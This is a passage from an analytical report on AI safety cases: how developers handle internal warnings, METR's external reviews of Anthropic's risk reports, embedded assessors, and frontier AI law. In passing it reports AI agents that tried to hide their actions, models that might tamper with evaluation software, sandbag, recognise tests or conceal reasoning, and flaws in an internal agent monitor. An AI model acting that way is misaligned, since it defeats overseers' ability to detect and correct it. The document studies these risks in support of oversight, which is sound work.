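If a developer ignored the only warning it ever received, the estimate is 1/3, or 33%. If it acted on 19 warnings and ignored one, the estimate is 20/22, or 91%. Outsiders seldom know enough to tell these two developers apart.

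The rule also treats all warnings alike, so it can overestimate how likely a developer is to act on a warning when doing so would be expensive. Some problems take an afternoon to fix, but withdrawing a popular model could cost a fortune. A developer that fixed 19 easy problems and ignored the one that would have delayed a launch is less likely to withdraw its model than the 91% estimate implies.

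A developer that deploys a system after a warning has not necessarily ignored the warning. In the invented example, the warning about strange behaviour was wrong 88% of the time, so a good developer would often investigate such a warning and then release the system. These decisions should count in its favour.

However, a reply to a warning does not prove that anyone investigated it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* lists the French bank Société Générale among organisations whose ordinary oversight failed to prevent severe harm. In January 2008 the bank discovered that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had built up enormous unauthorised positions, and it lost €4.9 billion closing them. Its internal inquiry found that its controls had raised more than 70 alerts about his trading. Staff had generally followed the procedures but had not checked his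 explanations thoroughly. An AI developer could likewise answer every warning without acting on any.

### The organisational counter-case

The outside reviewers of DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro made a broader objection in April 2026. One of the counter-cases in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* is that tests of the product alone cannot justify deploying an AI system capable of severe harm. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power also demand evidence about the organisation and its procedures. According to the reviewers, a case built only on product tests can fail in four ways:

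- Configuration management: developers keep changing a model after they have tested it. Unless they control the changes and repeat the tests, evidence about one version may not apply to the next.
- Evaluation infrastructure integrity: the testing software may be faulty. A model that the company uses internally might even have tampered with it, because the software is code that the model may be able to edit.
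- Organisational safety governance: testing a model cannot establish that the company will maintain its oversight, respond to new threats or resist commercial pressure. For that, the company needs defined routes for escalating concerns and people with the authority to veto a decision.
- Safety culture and competency: the people behind the evidence need to be competent, learn from incidents, report problems without fear of blame and keep putting safety before delivery.

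OpenAI's experience illustrates the first two. An update in April 2025 made GPT-4o sycophantic, and a misconfigured test produced wrong health scores in Astra's system card.

The reviewers consider any one of the four enough to undermine confidence in a deployment. This is too strong for small lapses, since a poorly documented change to one minor feature would not discredit everything else. It is reasonable for a serious failure, because an excellent safety culture cannot make up for testing the wrong model.

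The reviewers' counter-case is that evidence is missing; they do not claim that severe harm will occur. DeepMind's argument included no organisational commitment to stop economic pressure from weakening oversight, a risk DeepMind had acknowledged. DeepMind also described some of its test thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary", a weakness the reviewers thought a proper check of competence would have caught. DeepMind may have had good procedures that it did not publish. If so, it could answer much of the objection by showing reviewers those procedures and evidence that staff followed them.

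A developer known to have ignored warnings is in a worse position, because there is actual evidence against its governance and culture. It cannot rebut that evidence by publishing its procedures if the same procedures were in force when it ignored the warnings.

### Whether the organisation matters less as models improve

Some researchers give organisational evidence a smaller role. Feakins and colleagues criticise Hilton, Buhl and colleagues for implying in *Safety Cases* that arguments about an organisation and its training culture are relevant only to low-capability systems. A natural reason for this view is that a developer's carefulness may be reassurance enough if its model can do little harm, but nobody should accept it as proof of safety if the model could help someone kill thousands of people.

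Feakins and colleagues suggest that a more capable system is more likely to need a safe organisation around it. Frontier models are opaque, and if nobody can reliably predict what a model will do, safety depends heavily on whether its developer notices problems and responds.

The two views are compatible because a bad organisation can defeat the case for deploying a powerful model, even though a good one cannot establish that the model is safe. Similarly, a hospital would not let an untrained person operate because of their good character, but it would stop a well-trained surgeon who turned up drunk. For current frontier models, Feakins and colleagues have the stronger position, because the developers of these models rely heavily on safeguards that people have to maintain.

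It is less clear where a developer should record its organisational failures. A developer could easily leave an ignored warning about one product out of both its safety framework, which contains general rules, and its next safety case, which is about a different model. But the ignored warning affects every safety case that relies on promises by the same people, so the developer should record it in all of them.

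### What silence is worth

Executives may be reassured before a launch because nobody has objected. How reassured they should be depends on whether an objection would have reached them.

Suppose that, in the invented example, decision-makers receive warnings about 60% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones when the channel works. They hear nothing about the other 40% of unsafe systems and 90% of safe ones, so silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.90, or 0.44. Silence therefore lowers the risk from 2.2% to about 1.0%. If only a quarter of the warnings get through, the ratio is 0.85/0.975, or 0.87, and silence lowers the risk only to about 1.9%.

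| State of the channel | Unsafe systems that draw a warning | Safe systems that draw a warning | Risk if the deciders hear nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| It works | 60% | 10% | 1.0% |
| A quarter of warnings get through | 15% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| No warnings get through | 0% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Staff report small faults but hide serious ones | 5% | 10% | 2.3% |

In the last row, staff are comfortable mentioning a minor fault but afraid to mention one that would stop the launch, so a system they say nothing about is slightly more likely than average to be unsafe.

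Executives who wrongly believe that their channel works will think the risk is about half what it really is. This would not change the decision here, because every figure in the table is below the developer's limit of 3%. But suppose a riskier system still had a 5% chance of being unsafe after testing. If the channel worked and no warnings arrived, the risk would fall to 2.3%, and the developer could release the system. If only a quarter of warnings got through, the same silence would lower the risk only to 4.4%, and the developer would have to hold the system back. The test results are the same in both situations, so a broken channel alone can defeat a case that relied on silence.

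Ignoring a warning can damage the reporting channel, because colleagues who see it go unanswered may not bother to report the next problem. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, lists common reasons why people do not use reporting systems: the system is confusing, nobody follows up on reports, or they fear that someone will use a report against them. Staff may find it hard to challenge not only a manager but also an AI system. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) warns that people who do not feel safe disagreeing with an AI system's decisions are less able to oversee it.

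A developer can get some idea of whether its warning channel works by counting the warnings it receives. In the example, if the channel works, about 11% of the systems that pass their tests would draw a warning. The chance of hearing nothing about 20 such systems in a row is then about 10%, compared with 57% if only a quarter of warnings get through. Executives who have not heard an objection in years should therefore suspect the channel before concluding that their products are safe. They can test it by asking a trusted employee to report a planted fault and seeing whether the report arrives.

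### An unsafe system and an unjustified claim

A developer can lack good enough reasons to call a system safe even if the system is in fact safe. Similarly, a person who sells a used car without checking the brakes is not entitled to call it safe, even if the brakes turn out to be fine. If the developer has the burden of proof, not being entitled to call the system safe is enough to stop a launch, and nobody has to show that the system is unsafe.

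Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that nobody can make a well-justified deployment decision without understanding the system, its setting, the safety argument and the decision itself. They worry that executives under time pressure may approve safety cases, perhaps written by AI, that nobody has really understood. They propose that decision-makers should state in writing what they do and do not understand, and should be able to explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. The researchers worked through the proposal for a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for its robots, but they have not yet tried their tests of understanding on real decision-makers.

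The engineer who notices that the launch tests left out a configuration illustrates the difference between the two claims. Her warning is undercutting, because she has no evidence that the configuration is dangerous.

Suppose first that her manager ignores her, the company launches, and tests a month later find nothing wrong. The system was safe all along, but the company was not entitled to say so until the tests supplied the missing evidence, and then only about the configuration tested. The manager's conduct is still a reason to doubt the company's promises, since he would presumably have ignored her even if the configuration had been dangerous. Most ignored warnings probably end harmlessly like this.

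Now suppose the company takes her seriously. It spends two weeks testing a sample of the ways customers might use the configuration and finds nothing. The chief executive explains in writing why the remaining risk is acceptable and overrides her request for a longer delay. The model then causes serious harm in that configuration. The system was unsafe, but the company may well have been entitled to believe it was safe. In the invented example, even a good investigation cleared six unsafe systems along with 406 safe ones. The harm is a reason to withdraw the system immediately, but it does not prove that the company handled the warning badly.

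To judge that, someone has to read the written answer. If the company replied only that the model had passed its tests, it didn't address her objection that the tests had left something out. Barkett and colleagues found that in all three disasters they studied, managers followed the proper processes when they overruled concerns that people had raised through the proper channels. A record that the company answered her is therefore only weak evidence that anyone considered what she said.

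In another version, the manager never passes the warning on, and the chief executive approves the launch in good faith. The chief executive may be blameless, but the company is not entitled to call the system safe, even if it is, because the company held relevant evidence that it did not consider when deciding to launch. Otherwise a company could protect its case for deployment by keeping its executives ignorant.

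The reason the warning was lost determines how many decisions are in doubt. If the manager fell ill that afternoon, the problem is limited to one decision, and the company should arrange cover for absent managers. If managers routinely keep bad news from the chief executive, the company should review every past launch that relied on a lack of objections.

Finally, suppose the company ignored her warning about an earlier chatbot and now wants to release a coding agent, which it has tested thoroughly. The old failure is evidence that the company may not keep its promises, especially if the same people would have to keep a similar promise under similar pressure. It is hardly any evidence that the new agent is unsafe. The old failure matters less if the company has since replaced its managers and given its safety staff the power to stop a launch.

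Barkett and colleagues want developers to treat earlier successful deployments as "precedent rather than proof", and it is fair to treat earlier failures the same way. To be consistent, a developer that cites its past launches as a reason to trust the next one also cannot dismiss the warnings it ignored during those launches as outdated.

### Judging a decision after the outcome is known

People who know a disaster happened tend to think someone should have seen it coming. The legal scholars Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski showed this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). They asked people about a city's decision not to pay for a precaution against flooding. Among those who judged the risk in advance, 24% thought the city should take the precaution, while 57% of those who also learned that a flood had happened thought the city had been negligent not to take it. Instructions to guard against hindsight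 made no real difference.

The invented example suggests how this could distort an inquiry into a warning. Of the 511 systems that passed their tests but showed the strange behaviour, 60 were unsafe. If one of those 60 caused a disaster, investigators would find an engineer's report describing the problem, and it would look damning. They would be unlikely to look for the similar reports about the 451 safe systems. Dobbe makes the related point that investigators often blame operators for what they did wrong without asking what made sense in the circumstances.

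A developer can reduce the distortion by writing down its reasons before it knows the outcome. Reviewers could then judge a mix of past warnings, including many that came to nothing, without being told what happened after each one. They would ask whether someone competent investigated the warning, whether the answer addressed it, and whether the remaining risk was acceptable on the evidence available at the time.

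Some failures are hard to excuse as clear only in hindsight, though. If nobody read a serious warning, or a manager hid it, reviewers can criticise the developer without knowing whether harm followed.

Waiting for certainty would also be a mistake. Barkett and colleagues concede that the full evidence of an organisation's drift towards disaster exists only after the disaster. A board that waits for it will always act too late. A board can justify demanding more tests, a smaller release or a change in who decides with much weaker evidence than it would need to blame someone.

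### Repairing the case

A developer that has ignored a warning has to repair both the gap or fault that the warning concerned and the way the organisation handled the warning. Even the first repair can fail, as it did with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes the machine's history. After it overdosed a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, in 1985, the manufacturer could not reproduce the fault. It suspected a small switch, redesigned that part of the machine and claimed to have made it at least 100,000 times safer. In 1986 two patients in Tyler, Texas, died after overdoses caused by a software fault unrelated to the switch. The hospital's physicist and the machine's operator eventually worked out how to reproduce the software fault.

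Dobbe uses the term "root cause seduction" for the temptation to explain a complex accident by a single cause. An inquiry into an ignored warning can make this mistake by blaming one manager. It should find out why everyone who saw the warning thought it reasonable to carry on. If their bonuses all depended on meeting the same launch date, the manager's replacement will probably ignore warnings too. People will explain their reasons honestly only if they do not expect to be punished for them, but an inquiry that avoids blame can still hold people responsible for deliberate concealment.

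The developer then needs new tests that could detect the problem the warning described. Repeating the old tests is useless if the warning was that they could not detect it. In the engineer's case, the company only has to test the missing configuration.

Changing who has authority is harder, but without that change the developer has little reason to expect a different response next time. Barkett and colleagues recommend that developers answer safety objections in writing and escalate them outside the management chain responsible for the launch. They also want the safety organisation to have the power to delay or stop a deployment without being overruled by those managers. A staged release should move to the next stage only if there is positive evidence of safety, rather than continue until somebody proves it is dangerous.

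Kroll and colleagues add that being allowed to raise a concern achieves little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive. They cite a model from site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running. A team agrees in advance how much failure it will tolerate, and when it has used up this "error budget", new features have to wait. Leaders can often override the rule, but doing so requires a postmortem, a written review of what happened. An AI developer could set similar limits on unresolved safety warnings. The comparison is weak in one respect. Users notice an outage immediately and the company loses money, so leaders have a commercial reason to respect the limit, but a hidden safety fault may cost the company nothing for years.

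Someone independent should also confirm that the changes work. The people who misjudged the warning have an interest in saying the problem is fixed, and they may sincerely believe it. The checker could send a test warning through the new channel or review how the last ten real warnings were handled.

Several common responses would not restore the case by themselves. A new policy or a training course in safety culture may help, but Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as something a company can install like an operating system. More documents could add paperwork without improving safety. A year without reported problems or harm is also weak evidence, since staff may have stopped reporting problems and a dangerous fault may not have caused harm yet.

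A better record of acting on warnings would count in the developer's favor, but it takes time to build. By Laplace's rule, a developer that ignored its only warning would have to act on the next 19 to raise its estimated reliability from 33% to 91%.

Until then, the developer can make its case depend less on its promises. Uber did this after the fatal crash, when it resumed road tests on a short, slow loop with a second operator in each car. The case for those tests required much less trust in Uber than the case for the earlier ones. An AI developer could release a model to fewer users, remove its riskiest tools or make the shutdown automatic. It could then widen access as it gathered evidence that its staff report problems and its managers act on them.

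## Review by outsiders

Developers can ask outsiders to check their case for deployment. METR has the longest public record of doing this for one company, with five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports published between October 2025 and November 2026. The reviews show in some detail what a reviewer sees and what it can and cannot change.

### METR's first review

In summer 2025 Anthropic argued in a pilot report that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft for review on 20 August, with its proposed redactions marked. Anthropic also shared sample data from its alignment tests and, soon afterwards, a draft critique by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team.

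METR then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of the assumptions it wanted to rely on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. For example, one assumption was that nobody had trained the model to conceal a capability, and another was that nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, presumably so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. By the time it published, it had managed to interview only one, who said nothing substantially inconsistent with Anthropic's answers.

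The checklist did turn up one mistake. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may stop writing them down without giving them up. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer may have been an honest error, but METR could easily have relied on it.

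METR also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risks. That answer covers formal complaints, but not an objection that an engineer might have raised in a meeting and then dropped.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might pursue misaligned goals "instinctively", without spelling them out in its reasoning, and that Anthropic's tests might then miss them.

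### A survey of sixteen employees

The next two reviews concerned Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, again agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low, but disagreed with the supporting argument on two major points. METR thought the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests. It also thought Anthropic had very little evidence about the limits of what the model could do on its own, since the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees.

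During this review, Anthropic told METR privately that its experiments on covert side tasks had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at such tasks than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) returns to the survey. Anthropic had asked staff whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

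METR found several faults in this:

- The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If every participant had put the chance at 40%, the survey would have produced the same reassuring result.
- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, which could have pushed the results in one direction.
- The key question appeared under a heading about capabilities that "we don't expect to see".
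- One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering something different, but it still counted the response as a no.

METR stated in its March review that all five changed their answers. METR learned about the missing one only because Anthropic disclosed it in correspondence.

METR (2026) concluded that the risk was very low but that Anthropic's report did not establish this. METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It was persuaded by its own tests and by months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. The absence of such reports is decent evidence, because many people had access to the model and some would probably have noticed. But evidence from public use isn't available before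 release, so a reviewer judging the same report then might well have rejected it.

METR expected Anthropic to correct a miscount in its description of the survey. It published reviews of both the original report and the expected version, and recommended that readers use the review of the original. This is good practice, because that review lists the miscount among the report's significant problems, while the other assumes the correction and mentions the miscount only in a footnote and an appendix.

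### When Anthropic's policy requires a review

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires an external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public version is "significantly redacted". A version is significantly redacted if its readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that this is the case. The Trust can also request a review of any report, though that review may stay private.

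Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the Trust has to approve them. The reviewers must understand how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead, and their income and reputation must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people doing the review and their superiors cannot have one either, and they cannot be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company.

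Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, with only legally required redactions. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on whether the information is adequate, whether the reasoning is sound, which key claims they dispute and how the company could reduce the risk. Because readers of the public version cannot see what was redacted, reviewers also assess whether Anthropic's stated reasons for the redactions are justified and whether anything removed is material to their disagreements. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

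The 30 days may be too short. METR published its first review 69 days after it received the draft. The two reviews of Opus 4.6 took 29 and 63 days.

An external review can meet its deadline and still arrive too late to influence the decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before it goes to the board, and reviewers then have up to five weeks. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing external reviews before the board and the Trust do theirs, and may require this later. It calls the practice an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it.

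### Assessors inside the company

A reviewer who reads a report sees only what its writers chose to include, but in an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first ones. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities unknown to Anthropic. A reviewer would have been very unlikely to find them by reading a risk report.

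After the Hugging Face break-in, staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what its models had done. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Both companies have since made longer-term arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six members, who received company equipment and workspace. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

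The terms differ mainly in what the reviewers can see and what the company can keep out of print:

| Arrangement | Access | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Formal review under Anthropic's policy | The full risk report, with only legally necessary redactions | Reviewers must protect confidential information |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic, March to October 2026 | Internal reports and, for the first two reviews, answers to questions | Anthropic could redact or veto |
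| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, from November 2026 | An agreed scope for each assessor | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Boero (2026) emphasised the end of Anthropic's veto. Anthropic had not used the veto on METR's published reviews. Using it on the two reviews of Opus 4.6 would have been awkward, because Anthropic had let METR say publicly that each review was under way, and people would have asked what happened to it.

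In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw, since publishing it early could help attackers. There is much less reason to delay publishing a finding that managers ignored a warning.

Embedded assessors could learn about such a warning more easily than someone who reads reports, but they have no clear right to be told about it. Under its policy, Anthropic sends staff feedback on a risk report to the executives, the board and the Trust, but promises outside reviewers only the report. METR saw the stress-testing team's critique because Anthropic chose to share it. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies give assessors the same access as employees who do similar work, and give a reason whenever they refuse a request.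 They list interviews, meetings and messaging channels among the ways an assessor could gather information. At OpenAI, anyone assessing the safety case for a training run should also ask for the dissent report.

The engineer who noticed the untested configuration could now take her concern to an assessor working on site. But after the dismissals at OpenAI, she might hesitate unless the company had told staff that they may speak to its assessors. If the assessor's agreed scope covers only monitoring, the assessor might also have to tell her that launch tests fall outside it.

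### What the public cannot read

METR's November reviews show the benefits and drawbacks of deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

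According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic stated in its public report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Readers of the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two. The disagreement also shows a weakness in Anthropic's review rule, because the company itself decides whether a model has crossed the research threshold that makes a review compulsory.

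METR published a broader study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what had been redacted. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, but outsiders cannot check METR's interpretation.

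By contrast, Anthropic could have vetoed the earlier reviews, yet it removed almost nothing from them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported no redactions in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they had worked only from the company's internal report. As assessors see more, more of what they know is secret, so ending the veto does not necessarily give the public more of the evidence.

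Anthropic's reasons for secrecy are mostly good. It argues that some information would help malicious actors and that some, such as its computing power and training details, is commercially sensitive. It said the November redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which is a safety reason as well as a commercial one. METR judged the redactions in the 2025 report justified on balance. In the March 2026 review, it thought that disclosing any of the five redacted passages would have had some disadvantage for Anthropic and added little to the public's understanding of the risk, although it thought Anthropic could safely release part of one.

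Companies also have reason to worry about leaks from reviewers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they got no sensitive information. Charnock and colleagues add that companies may fear reputational or legal trouble if an assessor uncovers wrongdoing. That fear is understandable but a poor reason to limit access, since outside reviews are partly meant to find wrongdoing.

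Evidence about how fast AI is accelerating research is central to assessing the risk but also valuable to competitors, so the conflict between disclosure and secrecy will probably get worse. A company could reduce the damage from secrecy by letting a second organisation examine the secret material and publish its own conclusion. If the two disagreed, readers would at least know that the evidence was open to dispute.

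### How to review a safety case

The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case about scheming had almost no inside access. DeepMind clarified its main claim at the start and could comment on a draft near the end. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that the review took about four person-months, spread over six people, and gives advice for others doing similar reviews.

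Reviewers should first ask the developer what decision the safety case supports, what harm it rules out, what system and setting it covers, and how long it stays valid. They also need the engineering documents that identify hazards, estimate risks and derive safety requirements. DeepMind had not published any such documents with its argument, and the people who reviewed the argument could not tell whether any existed. Without these documents, a reviewer who notices a missing hazard can't tell whether the developer ruled it out or never considered it.

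The reviewers recommend working out independently how the system could cause severe harm before comparing the result with the developer's analysis, because someone who starts from the developer's list of dangers may never think to look beyond it. They also recommend deciding independently how rigorous the evidence needs to be, based on how much damage a failure could do, and then comparing that with the developer's judgment.

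Reviewers next look for defeaters in every step of the argument. In the review of DeepMind's argument, everyone on the team first read the case separately and noted their concerns, which keeps one person's first impression from steering the rest. Two of the reviewers then each took one branch of the argument and afterwards criticised each other's work.

Four person-months is little work for a large AI company, but it covered the review of only one argument about one kind of risk from one model. A developer that releases several models a year would need many such reviews, by people who know both AI and safety engineering. METR's reviews went faster partly because Anthropic answered its questions, more than two dozen of them for the March review alone, but METR often had to take the answers on trust. In 2025, for instance, it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more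 computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

### What a reviewer can do with a serious finding

Charnock and colleagues set out four options for what happens when an assessor finds something serious. There may be no formal procedure, or the assessor may take the finding to a designated senior employee responsible for safety, an independent oversight body such as the board, or the government.

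One proposal for outside review is that developers start by making a senior employee formally accountable for responding to the assessors. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a body like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. The developer would publish which recommendations it will adopt and later report on its progress, while the assessors would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. As the practice matures, particularly serious concerns would go to a government body if the company's own procedures had failed.

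This would give the engineer a second way to get her warning to the company's leaders, without going through her managers. But the company would still decide what to do about it unless the warning reached a government with the power to act.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR is also socially close to the people it assesses. By its own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's rules on conflicts of interest exclude relatives, partners and housemates, but not friends.

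Gyges is right about authority, because a bank supervisor's powers come from the law, whereas METR's access comes from Anthropic. The objection about independence is also serious, but METR's published work suggests that it doesn't simply approve what Anthropic writes. METR caught a miscounted survey answer, prompted Anthropic to correct a claim about training, and publicly called the evidence in one report inadequate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of several companies, notes that the companies could not block publication but acknowledges that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

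Outside assessors have some protection because a company that expelled them would attract attention. The company would attract less by letting an agreement expire, narrowing the scope of the next one or choosing a more lenient reviewer. It can also ignore the findings. When METR reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's evidence on automated research was inadequate, Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months, and Anthropic's policy did not require the company to withdraw the model or even to reply.

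## What the law requires and how courts treat a known warning

METR could tell Anthropic that its evidence was inadequate but could not force the company to act, as governments and courts sometimes can. The European Union, California and New York have each written rules for frontier developers. None requires a licence before release, and all three rely heavily on developers to describe and follow their own safety procedures. Courts usually become involved after someone has been harmed, when that person's lawyers demand the company's internal documents.

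### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025). The developer must evaluate such a model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

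The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The safety chapter comes closest to requiring a case for deployment. Before putting a model on the market, the developer normally has to send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the remaining risks are acceptable and what could make that justification fail. The developer may go ahead only if it has judged the risks acceptable, but it chooses the criteria itself and does not have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report.

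The chapter also gives examples of a healthy safety culture, including anonymous surveys in which staff are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that people use and managers act on. A regulator could therefore ask whether a developer had a channel for warnings and what it did with the warnings it received.

### California

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 53*, its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When they release a new model, they must also publish, in a system card or elsewhere, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries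 of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property in certain ways, such as a model helping with weapons or escaping control. The casualty threshold is far lower than OpenAI's own, which is in the thousands. But California sets no limit on how much of this risk is acceptable. A developer could publish an assessment that its model was dangerous and still release it without breaking SB 53, unless its own framework prohibited the release.

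This gives developers a reason to promise less. The Attorney General could enforce a promise to test every configuration that customers will use, but would have much more trouble enforcing one to make a "strong argument". The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company with these duties.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Hugging Face break-in may have fallen outside the narrow definition of such an incident. Most of the categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes deception that occurs in a test designed to elicit it. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame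 and colleagues (2026), lists a Reuters story reporting that OpenAI's agents had tried to hide what they had done, so lawyers could argue for or against including the break-in in this category.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An internal warning matters here even if no accident follows. If an engineer emailed executives about a serious gap and the company announced the next day that its tests had found none, the company would struggle to claim good faith.

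### New York

The RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They brought the law close to California's.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), drops this ban, which would have been the strictest rule in any of these laws. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California does, and higher penalties for repeat offenders. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write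 further rules, so New York's requirements may grow without another vote of the legislature.

| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes | Yes | From 1 January 2027 |
| Due at release | A report to the AI Office justifying the risk | Public summaries of risk assessments | Public summaries of risk assessments |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
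| False or misleading statements | Fines for misleading the Commission when it asks for information | Forbidden, with a good-faith exception | Forbidden, with a good-faith exception |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Own protection for staff | Yes, through EU whistleblower law | Yes, for some staff | No |

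### Federal law

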